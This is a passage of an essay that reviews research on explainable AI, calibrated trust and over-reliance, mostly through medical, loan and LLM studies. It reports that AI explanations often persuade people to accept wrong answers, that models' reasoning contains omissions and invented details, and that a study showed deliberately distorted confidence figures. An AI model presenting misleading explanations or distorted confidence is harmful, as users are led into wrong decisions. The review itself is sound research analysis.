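The ranking also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose all 100 outputs are diagnoses of "harmless". A user who accepts a wrong output misses a melanoma, and one who rejects a correct output removes a harmless mole. If missing a melanoma is five times as bad as removing a harmless mole, accepting a wrong output has a weight of 5 and rejecting a correct one has a weight of 1. If all the outputs are instead diagnoses of "melanoma", the weights are reversed, because rejecting a correct output means missing a melanoma.

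| | Right decisions | Cost if accepting a wrong output is five times as bad | Cost if rejecting a correct output is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| A | 80 | 92 | 28 |
| B | 84 | 40 | 56 |
| C | 68 | 96 | 96 |

When missed melanomas come from accepting wrong outputs, A is much worse than no explanation. Its users would do better to ignore the program and remove every mole, at a cost of 80. In the last column, A is the best of the four, even though B's users are far better at telling good outputs from bad. A does well there mainly because its users have almost stopped checking, and accepting every output would cost only 20.

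Fok and Weld give an example in which two people's reliance on a program is equally well calibrated, but their decisions improve by different amounts. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with a program that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them always tell when it is right, so they accept those answers and otherwise rely on themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the program, Avery's accuracy rises 2 points to 82%, and Blake's rises 5 points to 55%.

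Error rates can also count a sensible choice as a mistake. Suppose two loan applications are identical. A program predicts that both applicants will repay, and the loan officer, who knows that it is usually right about such people, approves both. One of them defaults. The ordinary measure counts that approval as overreliance, although nobody could have told the two applicants apart. In the comments on her 2023 blog post *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it*, Hullman wants a definition that doesn't penalise choices that were rational at the time. Fok and Weld similarly propose calling reliance appropriate when a person follows the system in cases where it can be expected to do better than they would.

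Similarly, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that when systems estimate their own uncertainty, good scores on standard measures such as calibration error don't guarantee that the estimates will lead to useful decisions.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Users who make poor decisions with a program may follow it too often or too rarely, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures the loss from each kind of error separately. Like Schemmer and colleagues' measures, it uses only cases where the person's own answer differs from the program's.

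Suppose a clinician and a program disagree about 100 moles, 50 in clear photographs and 50 in blurred ones. The program is right about 45 of the moles in clear photographs but only 15 of those in blurred ones. An ideal chooser would follow the program on the clear photographs and the clinician on the blurred ones. The clinician actually follows the program on 40 clear photographs and 20 blurred ones, picked at random within each group.

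| Who chooses | Times the program's answer wins | Right decisions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the program | 100 | 60 |
| The clinician | 60 | 64 |
| An ideal chooser who must follow the program 60 times | 60 | 76 |
| An ideal chooser with no restriction | 50 | 80 |

The clinician makes 4 more right decisions than she would by always following the program, out of a possible gain of 20. She loses 4 of the other 16 by following the program too often (80 − 76), which is the reliance loss, 20% of the possible gain. She loses the remaining 12 by following it in the wrong cases (76 − 64), which is the discrimination loss, 60% of the possible gain. Telling her to trust the program less would address only the smaller loss, while an explanation that pointed out the blur could address both.

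The researchers applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with help from a program about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't improve performance because they led people to rely on the program too much. The re-analysis confirmed that participants relied on it too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of the loss in performance came from failing to tell when the program was likely to be right, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

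The size of that loss is uncertain. To estimate what an ideal chooser could do, the researchers treated the patterns in their data as the true ones. When questions are long and varied, this almost assumes that the ideal chooser knows the answers, which exaggerates how much a person could have noticed. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

In the hotel-review experiment, heat maps and a statement of the program's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. Knowing how accurate the program had been apparently helped people choose between its answer and their own more than seeing which words it had used did.

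### When the utility function is wrong or contested

All these calculations need a utility function, and the people affected may not agree on one. A surgeon, an insurer and a patient could disagree about how many needless operations are as bad as one missed melanoma. Even a harmless-looking choice of utility function can imply a rule that no doctor would follow, as in the biopsy calculation.

Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers can test many utility functions at once. Blackwell defined one signal as more informative than another if decisions based on it can be at least as good under every utility function. For a yes-or-no state, researchers need to check only a family of simple functions, each with a different probability at which the decision-maker should switch from one action to the other.

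The same idea applies to the 100-case example. B is better than no explanation however the two kinds of error are weighted, because its users reject the same number of correct outputs and accept fewer wrong ones. A is better than B when rejecting a correct output is more than one and a half times as bad as accepting a wrong one. Testing many functions can therefore show when a disagreement about values doesn't matter, but when it does, somebody still has to decide whose values to use. Hullman accepts that choosing a decision to study remains partly subjective.

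The method can't be applied to some decisions. For example, past data may be of little use in predicting whether an unusual new company will succeed, and Hullman and colleagues concede that explanations might play a very different role in such cases.

An explanation may also reveal that the utility function is wrong. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation is that the physics department mistreats women. Some students would enrol anyway out of indignation. Measured by later regret, the explanation has made their decisions worse, but they have also learned something that matters to them and that the measure ignored. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases like this. Researchers could add the students' other values to the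 utility function, but might not know to do so until someone had seen the explanation.

### Appeal, responsibility and respect

The person who reads an explanation is not always the one who makes the decision. A refused loan applicant may want to know whether the bank made a mistake, or what to change before applying again. Hullman and colleagues can treat the second question as a decision in which the applicant chooses among possible changes to the application. An explanation is good if it leads to changes that bring the bank's prediction closer to the desired one. Whether to appeal, and on what grounds, can also be a decision that the explanation helps the applicant make.

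Philosophers have argued that people are owed such explanations. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to the rules. She thinks that in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to leave, opaque decisions threaten this interest, and that the burden of protecting it is tolerable. European data protection law already gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, although lawyers dispute whether this amounts to a right to explanation (*Explanation and the Right to Explanation*).

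Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important moral purposes and ask for more precision about when. An applicant refused because of a typing error, for example, may need only a quick correction. But self-advocacy requires the real reason for a decision, which the decision standard does not. If a bank gives an applicant a false reason that happens to lead her to a successful new application, her decision has improved, but she still can't object to the real reason.

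Explanations also matter for responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable for an action, or owing others one's reasons for it, from deserving blame. A clinician who removes a mole because a program recommended it may have made the best available choice but have little to tell a patient who asks why. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, participants thought that AI advisers should justify their decisions to the same extent as human judges.

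Another reader of Hullman's post argues that responsibility can affect an explanation's value. A radiologist who will have to answer for mistakes may reasonably refuse to use a program she can't review, even one that is more accurate than most experts. An explanation could persuade her to use it, and patients might benefit even if the explanation made her decisions slightly worse than if she had followed the program blindly. Researchers can account for this under the decision standard by comparing outcomes with and without the explanation across all patients, including those whose radiologists would otherwise not use the program.

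Respect is harder to account for under the decision standard. Suppose a loan applicant has no grounds for appeal and no realistic way to qualify, so an explanation has no value as a guide to action. Many people would still think it wrong to refuse her without giving a reason. A defender of the decision standard could assign utility to treating her with respect, but that number would only record a moral judgment made on other grounds.

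## Whether warranted trust needs reasons or only a record of reliability

A hospital could test a melanoma program on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses and show its clinicians the results, without explaining any of the program's outputs. If the clinicians trusted the program because of those results, their trust would be warranted, since a worse program would have scored lower. Some philosophers conclude that warranted trust needs only a record of reliability. If they are right, it is a mistake to score explanations by the trust they produce, because test results can produce that trust without explanations.

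### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, start from the idea that trusting someone means relying on them without checking up on them. A physician who uses a diagnostic program but has a colleague confirm its every diagnosis relies on the program while trusting it very little. Ferrario and Loi sort physicians by how much they check the program and by whether they have good grounds for thinking it trustworthy.

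| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds | Has used the program many times and knows its pattern of errors | Finds it useful but watches for obvious mistakes |
| Lacks good grounds | Likes the interface, or has heard colleagues praise it | Started the job a few days ago and has never used it |

Only the physician at the top left has the kind of trust they think explanations should foster, and only if she checks so little because of her good grounds. If she checks little because the hospital gives her no opportunity, she doesn't have that trust, however many favourable trials she has read.

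On this account, explainability fosters trust if it gives users good reason to believe that the program is trustworthy and that belief justifiably leads them to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either for physicians. Tests, unlike heat maps, measure how often a program is right. A heat map is also most useful to physicians when an output looks suspicious, and studying the map is a form of monitoring.

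They describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a program about an image. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience. Then he sees on a heat map that the pixels that most influenced the program's output are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgment. The explanation helped him only because he was checking the program rather than trusting it.

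Ferrario and Loi argue that even when developers use explanations to find and fix faults, the improved program's test results, rather than the explanations, justify trust, and physicians needn't care how the developers achieved them. They add that it would be unjustified to prefer an explainable program tested on little data to an unexplainable one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

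They are right about that comparison, but an explanation and a record can also work together. The loan officer in the earlier example needed both to be justified in no longer checking her bank's predictions for employees.

Ferrario and Loi see more promise in explanations when it is the patient who must decide whether to trust. Patients depend on the physician and the program together, and this pair becomes more reliable if explanations help the physician catch errors. It follows that the public can trust medical AI only if physicians don't trust it completely. Ferrario and Loi also suggest that explainability can stand in for evidence about such pairs, since it is hard to get much test data on them. But explainability is a poor substitute for that evidence, because explanations may not make the pair more accurate. In the first of the two melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues, they barely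 changed the clinicians' accuracy, which was discovered only by testing clinicians and program together.

### Reliability as a justification

The philosopher Juan Durán has made the most detailed case for relying on a record. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if its outputs are usually true. Durán and Nico Formanek first proposed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), because no one can survey all the relevant steps of a large computation.

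Reliability in this sense is a tendency to get cases right, so a program could get its first hundred right by luck without being reliable. A clinician could use a reliable program without knowing that it is reliable. By Durán's definition, she would be justified in believing its diagnoses, but her trust would not be warranted, because she would trust the program just as much if it were unreliable. For her trust to be warranted, she needs evidence that the program is reliable.

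Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe three sources of such evidence. Developers can measure error rates with methods that suit the program's purpose, they can build the program on accepted scientific knowledge, and other scientists can test and debate its outputs. For example, a program called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the program agreed to be cautious about recommending the drug for those patients. Durán and Pozzi think that debates like this can justify relying on an output without anyone examining how the algorithm works. The researchers still gave reasons, but these were reasons for and against using the drug.

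Durán does not think accuracy alone is enough to warrant trust. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from everyone else. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán replies that a person's facial features do not justify believing that they are a criminal, however well the network sorts photographs. He also notes that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

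A defender of explanations can reject this network too, on the grounds that an explanation would show it using nothing relevant to crime. Both sides therefore want more evidence than a high score, but they disagree about whether that evidence must concern the system's inner workings.

Durán and Pozzi argue that looking inside a system leads to a regress. A heat map comes from a second program, which may misdescribe the first. Checking the second program would require a third, and so on. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers that many explanation methods are not black boxes, and that some correctly describe part of what a system does. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, identifies a change to the input that would alter the output. Reliabilists also have their own reason not to raise this objection, because if a good test record can justify belief in a melanoma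 program, it can also justify belief in a heat-map program, which ends the regress.

Durán and Pozzi raise two problems for their own view. First, people may have only a few indicators of a system's reliability and give those too much weight. Second, a generally reliable program may classify a patient with cancer as healthy. The program still counts as reliable, but it is unclear whether the patient's physicians may keep relying on it as before. A single miss is expected from a program that is right 95% of the time. It matters a great deal whether the miss was isolated or the first sign of a pattern, and an error rate can't show which from one case. An explanation sometimes could, for instance if it showed that the program had responded to a surgeon's ink mark.

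### Whether communicating reliability is enough

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that AI systems don't need to be trustworthy in the moral sense, and that it is enough to tell people how reliable the systems are. To trust someone morally is to expect them to do the right thing for the right reasons. Machines can't recognise right and wrong, so this kind of trust in them is misplaced. Dorsch and Deroy also think it is unnecessary, because we need moral trust when we can't tell how competent someone is at a task, and developers can measure the competence of a program trained on cases with known answers. They would use the word "trustworthy" only when it means something more than "reliable".

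One of the scores they have in mind is F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's melanoma diagnoses that are right) with recall (the share of melanomas it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect. Suppose two programs examine 2,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas.

| | Melanomas caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
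| Program X | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% | 0.62 |
| Program Y | 100 | 25 | 80% | 50% | 0.62 |

X and Y have the same F1 score, but Y misses 100 melanomas and X misses only 40. A clinician who knew only that score could not tell which program misses more.

A published reply to Dorsch and Deroy raises this kind of difficulty. The reply accepts that people should use reliability scores as far as they can, but points out that somebody has to choose the scores, and may choose badly or with a bias. New cases also always differ somewhat from the training cases. The difficulty is greater for language models, because people use them for so many tasks that no one can have a score for each. The reply concludes that morally trustworthy machines might still have a small role, if anyone could build them.

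The gaps are real, but a moral machine seems an odd way to fill them. Knowing that a program is sensitive to moral norms wouldn't help a clinician work out how many melanomas it misses. The reply mentions the more obvious remedy of trusting the people and institutions that choose the scores.

Dorsch and Deroy argue against moral trust, not against explanations, and their main example suggests a use for explanations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores each case to help child welfare workers decide whether to investigate reports of mistreatment. The workers have noticed that the score rises with the number of allegations, and they know that parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. A worker who knows both facts can discount a high score in such a dispute. The program's overall reliability score would not have given her a reason to do so.

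### Where a record runs out

A record of reliability describes past cases, so its value depends on how similar the next case is to them. Suppose a melanoma program gets 90% of 1,000 test cases right: 855 of 900 ordinary moles, but only 45 of 100 lesions on the soles of the feet. In a foot clinic, it would be wrong more often than right.

Someone who thinks a record of reliability is enough will say that developers should publish separate results for feet, but developers can't do this for every difference that might matter. If they divided the 1,000 cases by ten parts of the body, five ranges of skin colour and four age groups, they would have 200 groups with an average of five cases each, too few to estimate the program's accuracy in any group. Someone has to decide which divisions are worth testing, and an explanation of what the program responds to can help them decide.

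Buijsman also argues that a clinician may have reason to doubt a program's conclusion about a particular patient even if the program deserves trust in general. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose case against requiring explanations Buijsman examines, favours other tools for dealing with such doubts. Software can already flag cases that are unlike the training data, but Buijsman objects that a flag doesn't show whether the program has handled an unusual case sensibly or gone badly wrong.

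Disagreements raise the same problem. When two physicians reach different diagnoses, they ask each other for reasons. Krishnan thinks knowing which features a program tracks can be enough. For example, if the program reaches the same diagnosis as the physician but uses different signs, she can be more confident in the diagnosis. Buijsman replies that when the physician and the program have used the same signs and still disagree, she needs to know which of them weighed the signs better.

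Medicine also provides the best-known argument for the other side. The ethicist Alex John London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Clinical trials justify such treatments even without an explanation of how they work. Buijsman answers that a diagnostic program is more like a decision-maker than a pill, and that doctors can give reasons for their decisions even when they can't explain how a drug works. This is true, but a doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is often that it has worked for similar patients, which is a record of reliability.

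Buijsman argues that the case against requiring explanations for trust is incomplete, but he does not claim to have shown that trust requires them. He suspects that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they know a program's reasons.

### Confidence figures without explanations

Defenders of records can answer the problem of individual cases with confidence figures. A program can attach a figure to each output, and developers can check the figures against results. If a weather program's figures are well calibrated, for example, it rains on 80% of the days for which the program gives an 80% chance of rain. A user then has information about the case in front of her, even if the program gives no reasons.

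In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether better-calibrated probability estimates change what people do. In one experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a program's estimate of the chance of rain, and rated how likely they were to cancel. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the estimated chance of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases, learned the real outcome of each, and rated their trust in the program.

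Calibration cut the average gap between stated and actual probabilities from about 9 percentage points to less than 1 for rain, and from about 6 points to less than 1 for loans. But participants given calibrated figures reported about the same trust as those given the original ones, and their decisions followed the program's predictions about as closely.

The researchers also tried adjusting the calibrated figures to suit the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make choices under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The standard formula is

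w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is how likely it feels, and γ sets the size of the distortion. With the researchers' value of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. To make people feel that something is about 80% likely, the program should therefore display a figure of about 90%. With this adjustment, participants' decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, in both experiments. Reported trust still didn't change.

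The accurate figures had little effect, and the ones that did have an effect were deliberately inaccurate. This is a problem for the view that publishing accurate figures is enough. Whether developers may display inaccurate figures depends partly on their duty not to mislead users. The study also measured how closely people followed the program, not whether they were right to. Twenty cases may be too few for anyone to notice errors of 6 to 9 points, but participants did notice a much larger fault. They trusted the program least when the researchers made the outcomes random, which made its predictions worthless.

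With more practice, people can learn to interpret even badly calibrated confidence figures. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a program's answers to visual puzzles, each with a confidence figure, and asked whether each answer was right. The puzzles were unsolvable, so the figure was the only useful information. Participants had 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had judged correctly.

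| Confidence figures | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when the program was likely to be wrong) | 42% | 69% |

This is direct evidence that people can achieve case-level calibration without explanations, but the conditions were favourable. The figures were so informative that an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time, and feedback was immediate. A clinician may wait weeks for a laboratory result, and may never get one for a mole she decides not to remove. Even in the experiment, 44% of the people with reversed figures failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. A single sentence of explanation might have helped those who failed.

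In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the system was more certain, but their confidence was about the same whether they saw an explanation of the system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that the system's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Such explanations, unlike a confidence figure alone, give people something they can check for themselves.

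### Reasons owed to the people affected

Some arguments for explanations don't depend on whether explanations help people spot errors. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, accepts that people can justifiably trust a pill without knowing how it works, as long as they know when to take it and tests have shown it to be safe and effective. But Cheon denies that the same holds for systems that judge people, such as those used in sentencing or hiring. People expect these decisions to be fair as well as accurate, and nobody can tell whether the grounds for a decision were acceptable without knowing what they were.

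Auditors can also build a record of a system's fairness by comparing outcomes for different groups. That answers part of Cheon's worry, but a defendant can't learn from group statistics whether the court used a false entry in his file.

Cheon thinks developers owe explanations both to the people affected by a decision, so that their trust can be warranted, and to the people who make the decision, so that they can remain in control of it. A doctor who can't tell when to rely on a program has no good basis for accepting or rejecting its diagnosis, yet she has to answer to the patient. Cheon allows that greater accuracy in medical diagnosis, or the need for speed in an emergency, can outweigh the duty to explain.

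In the medical case, the argument about control is weaker than it looks. Cheon's own condition for pills is that people know when to use them, and a doctor could learn when to use a program from detailed test results. The argument about fair grounds is stronger, because it concerns what the decision was based on and not just how often such decisions are right.

### Building for trustworthiness

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, advise developers to aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. They call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and she would be justified in believing that it does. The second condition, which is unusual, makes trustworthiness depend partly on the person. A new cancer detector could be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about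 it.

They give three reasons for their advice. Developers have far more control over how well a system works than over users' attitudes, which also depend on advertising, past experience and friends' opinions. A trustworthy system will usually do less harm than an untrustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it. And trust in a bad system tends to collapse when the system fails, while a good system can earn trust over time.

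Explanations bear on the second condition, since understanding a system can justify the belief that it works properly. The results of a good trial can also justify that belief, and they might be all the oncologist needs. The proposal therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it does change how developers should judge an explanation. They should ask whether it gives this user good grounds for believing that the system works, which it can do without raising her trust.

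### What each side has to show

Anyone who thinks a record of reliability is enough has to show that it covers the contract, the kinds of cases and the conditions in which people will use the system. They also have to show that someone will keep the record up to date and that users will respond to it. The rain and loan experiments suggest that publishing better figures does not guarantee that users will respond.

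Defenders of explanations have to show that reasons add something to a good record, which requires comparing a record plus explanations with the record alone, rather than comparing explanations with no information at all. Researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same detailed test results and confidence figures for a program that diagnoses moles from photographs, and give one of the groups explanations as well. After a few weeks, they would introduce photographs from a new camera that makes the program fail on certain moles. If the group with explanations rejected more of the wrong diagnoses without rejecting more of the correct ones, that would support giving reasons a role in warranted trust.

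No such experiment could show whether a defendant is owed the reasons for a decision about his freedom. People who defend explanations because defendants are owed them need a moral argument, and they have no reason to judge an explanation's success by how much the defendant trusts the system afterwards.

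## Whether explanations bring trust into line with trustworthiness

Explanations can help people trust a system appropriately only if people use them well. A clinician who reads the explanation of a wrong diagnosis may spot the mistake or find the diagnosis more convincing. In most experiments since 2019, explanations have done little to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, and they have often made people accept more of both. In most of the exceptions, the explanation gave people something they could check for themselves.

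### The first experiments

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the quality of a program and the accuracy of its explanations. They recruited 327 people to look for offensive tweets, and 286 gave usable answers. Each participant sorted 15 tweets alone, then sorted the same tweets again while seeing a program's verdicts. One program was right 97% of the time and another 76%. A third was right only 3% of the time because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels.

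Some participants saw only the verdicts. Others also saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that most influenced the program or words chosen at random. At the end, everyone filled in a questionnaire that scored their trust from 1 to 5.

| Program's accuracy | Trust with no explanation | Trust with faithful highlights | Trust with random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
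| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations didn't raise trust in any of the programs, and nobody was fooled by the worst one. But the faithful highlights didn't improve calibration either. The gap in trust between the best program and the worst was 0.8 points with them and 1.0 without, and better calibration would have widened it. Participants had little need of help, since anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive, whereas a clinician can't see from a photograph whether a diagnosis of melanoma is right. The worst program was also wrong 97% of the time, which is true of few real programs.

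Participants' behaviour didn't match the trust they reported. When the best program made a mistake, participants with faithful highlights gave up a correct answer to follow the program in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 17% for those with random highlights and 6% for those with none. The group with no highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the program's wrong answers. Each participant saw only about one such mistake, and each group had about thirty people, so these percentages come from very few decisions.

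Two later studies found much the same problem. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy reported in 2020 that people adjusted their trust from case to case when they saw how confident a program was in each prediction, but not when they saw which factors had led to it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published experiments on three tasks, including the law school questions mentioned earlier. Explanations made people more likely to accept the program's answers, right or wrong.

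In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and most explanations don't make checking easier. They tested this idea in five experiments in which 731 people worked on mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the program's answer easy to check. The size of the reward for a right answer also made a difference.

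### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

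This analysis measured performance, not trust. An explanation could stop some people from following bad advice and lead others to reject good advice, and the two effects would cancel out. The average also mixes many kinds of explanation. It is good evidence that adding just any explanation does not reliably improve decisions, but it doesn't rule out that some kinds do.

Whether people or the AI system did better alone mattered a great deal. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the program 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the program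 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to follow a program. If so, the people who most need help judging a program's output are also the worst at judging its explanations.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments on generative AI and add them to the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, the gain from working with AI rather than alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The result is exploratory because the team tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. The team reports no similar advantage when people working with AI are compared with the better of the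 human or the AI alone.

Even if the advantage is real, better calibration may not be the cause. People may have scored higher just because they accepted more outputs, like the users given explanation A in the 100-case example.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

Testing whether an explanation helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones requires showing them both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people in the United States. Each participant used a fictional language model called Theta to help answer eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

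Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly, and nobody told participants this. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. ChatGPT had written the explanations when asked why each answer, right or wrong, was correct. They therefore gave reasons for an answer and did not describe how a model had reached it.

| What participants saw | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | Right answers overall |
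|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the top row, participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

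Kim and colleagues report that explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Agreement rose 11 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. Participants also couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, rating the justification an average of 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations of wrong answers also reduced how often participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65.3% of the time to 27.6%.

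Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so a participant who opened one could often see that Theta was mistaken. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of this difference may be because those who did were more careful to begin with.

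Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as 213 million and 430 million. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and they appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the gap.

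Whether explanations did harm overall depends on how often a system is right. Theta was right half the time, far less often than current language models are on most factual questions. If it had been right 90% of the time, and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have answered 63% of the questions correctly with the answer alone, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Explanations would then have been more useful than sources, simply because they persuaded people to accept more answers. People would have scored even higher, 90%, if they had agreed with every answer.

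### Which errors readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how people respond to flawed explanations. Their 800 participants each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

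| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and fabrications, and their trust fell accordingly. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. Even when the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of readers reported an error, so a missing step raised the rate of reports by only about 24 percentage points. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked every reader directly whether there was an error.

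Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to know what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Omissions matter because they were the most common flaw when the team examined the reasoning of six AI models. They were also the problem in the bail study, where explanations that left out race won the law students' trust.

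Having AI models check the reasoning for people doesn't solve the problem. The six models detected only 30% to 68% of the omissions. When Park and colleagues told a model to look specifically for missing steps, it caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82, so they shared about two thirds of their variance. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust a system for reaching the verdict they favour rather than for reasoning well. Such trust may be partly reasonable, because on a moral question with no answer key, someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has some reason not to trust the system with similar questions. But it would not help her discover that her own view was mistaken.

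The researchers also varied the wording from cautious ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "clearly"). Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with cautious wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases with sound reasoning, where any reported error is a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore make readers less willing to report errors in general, as well as less able to find them.

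Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without it.

### Warnings, examples and experience

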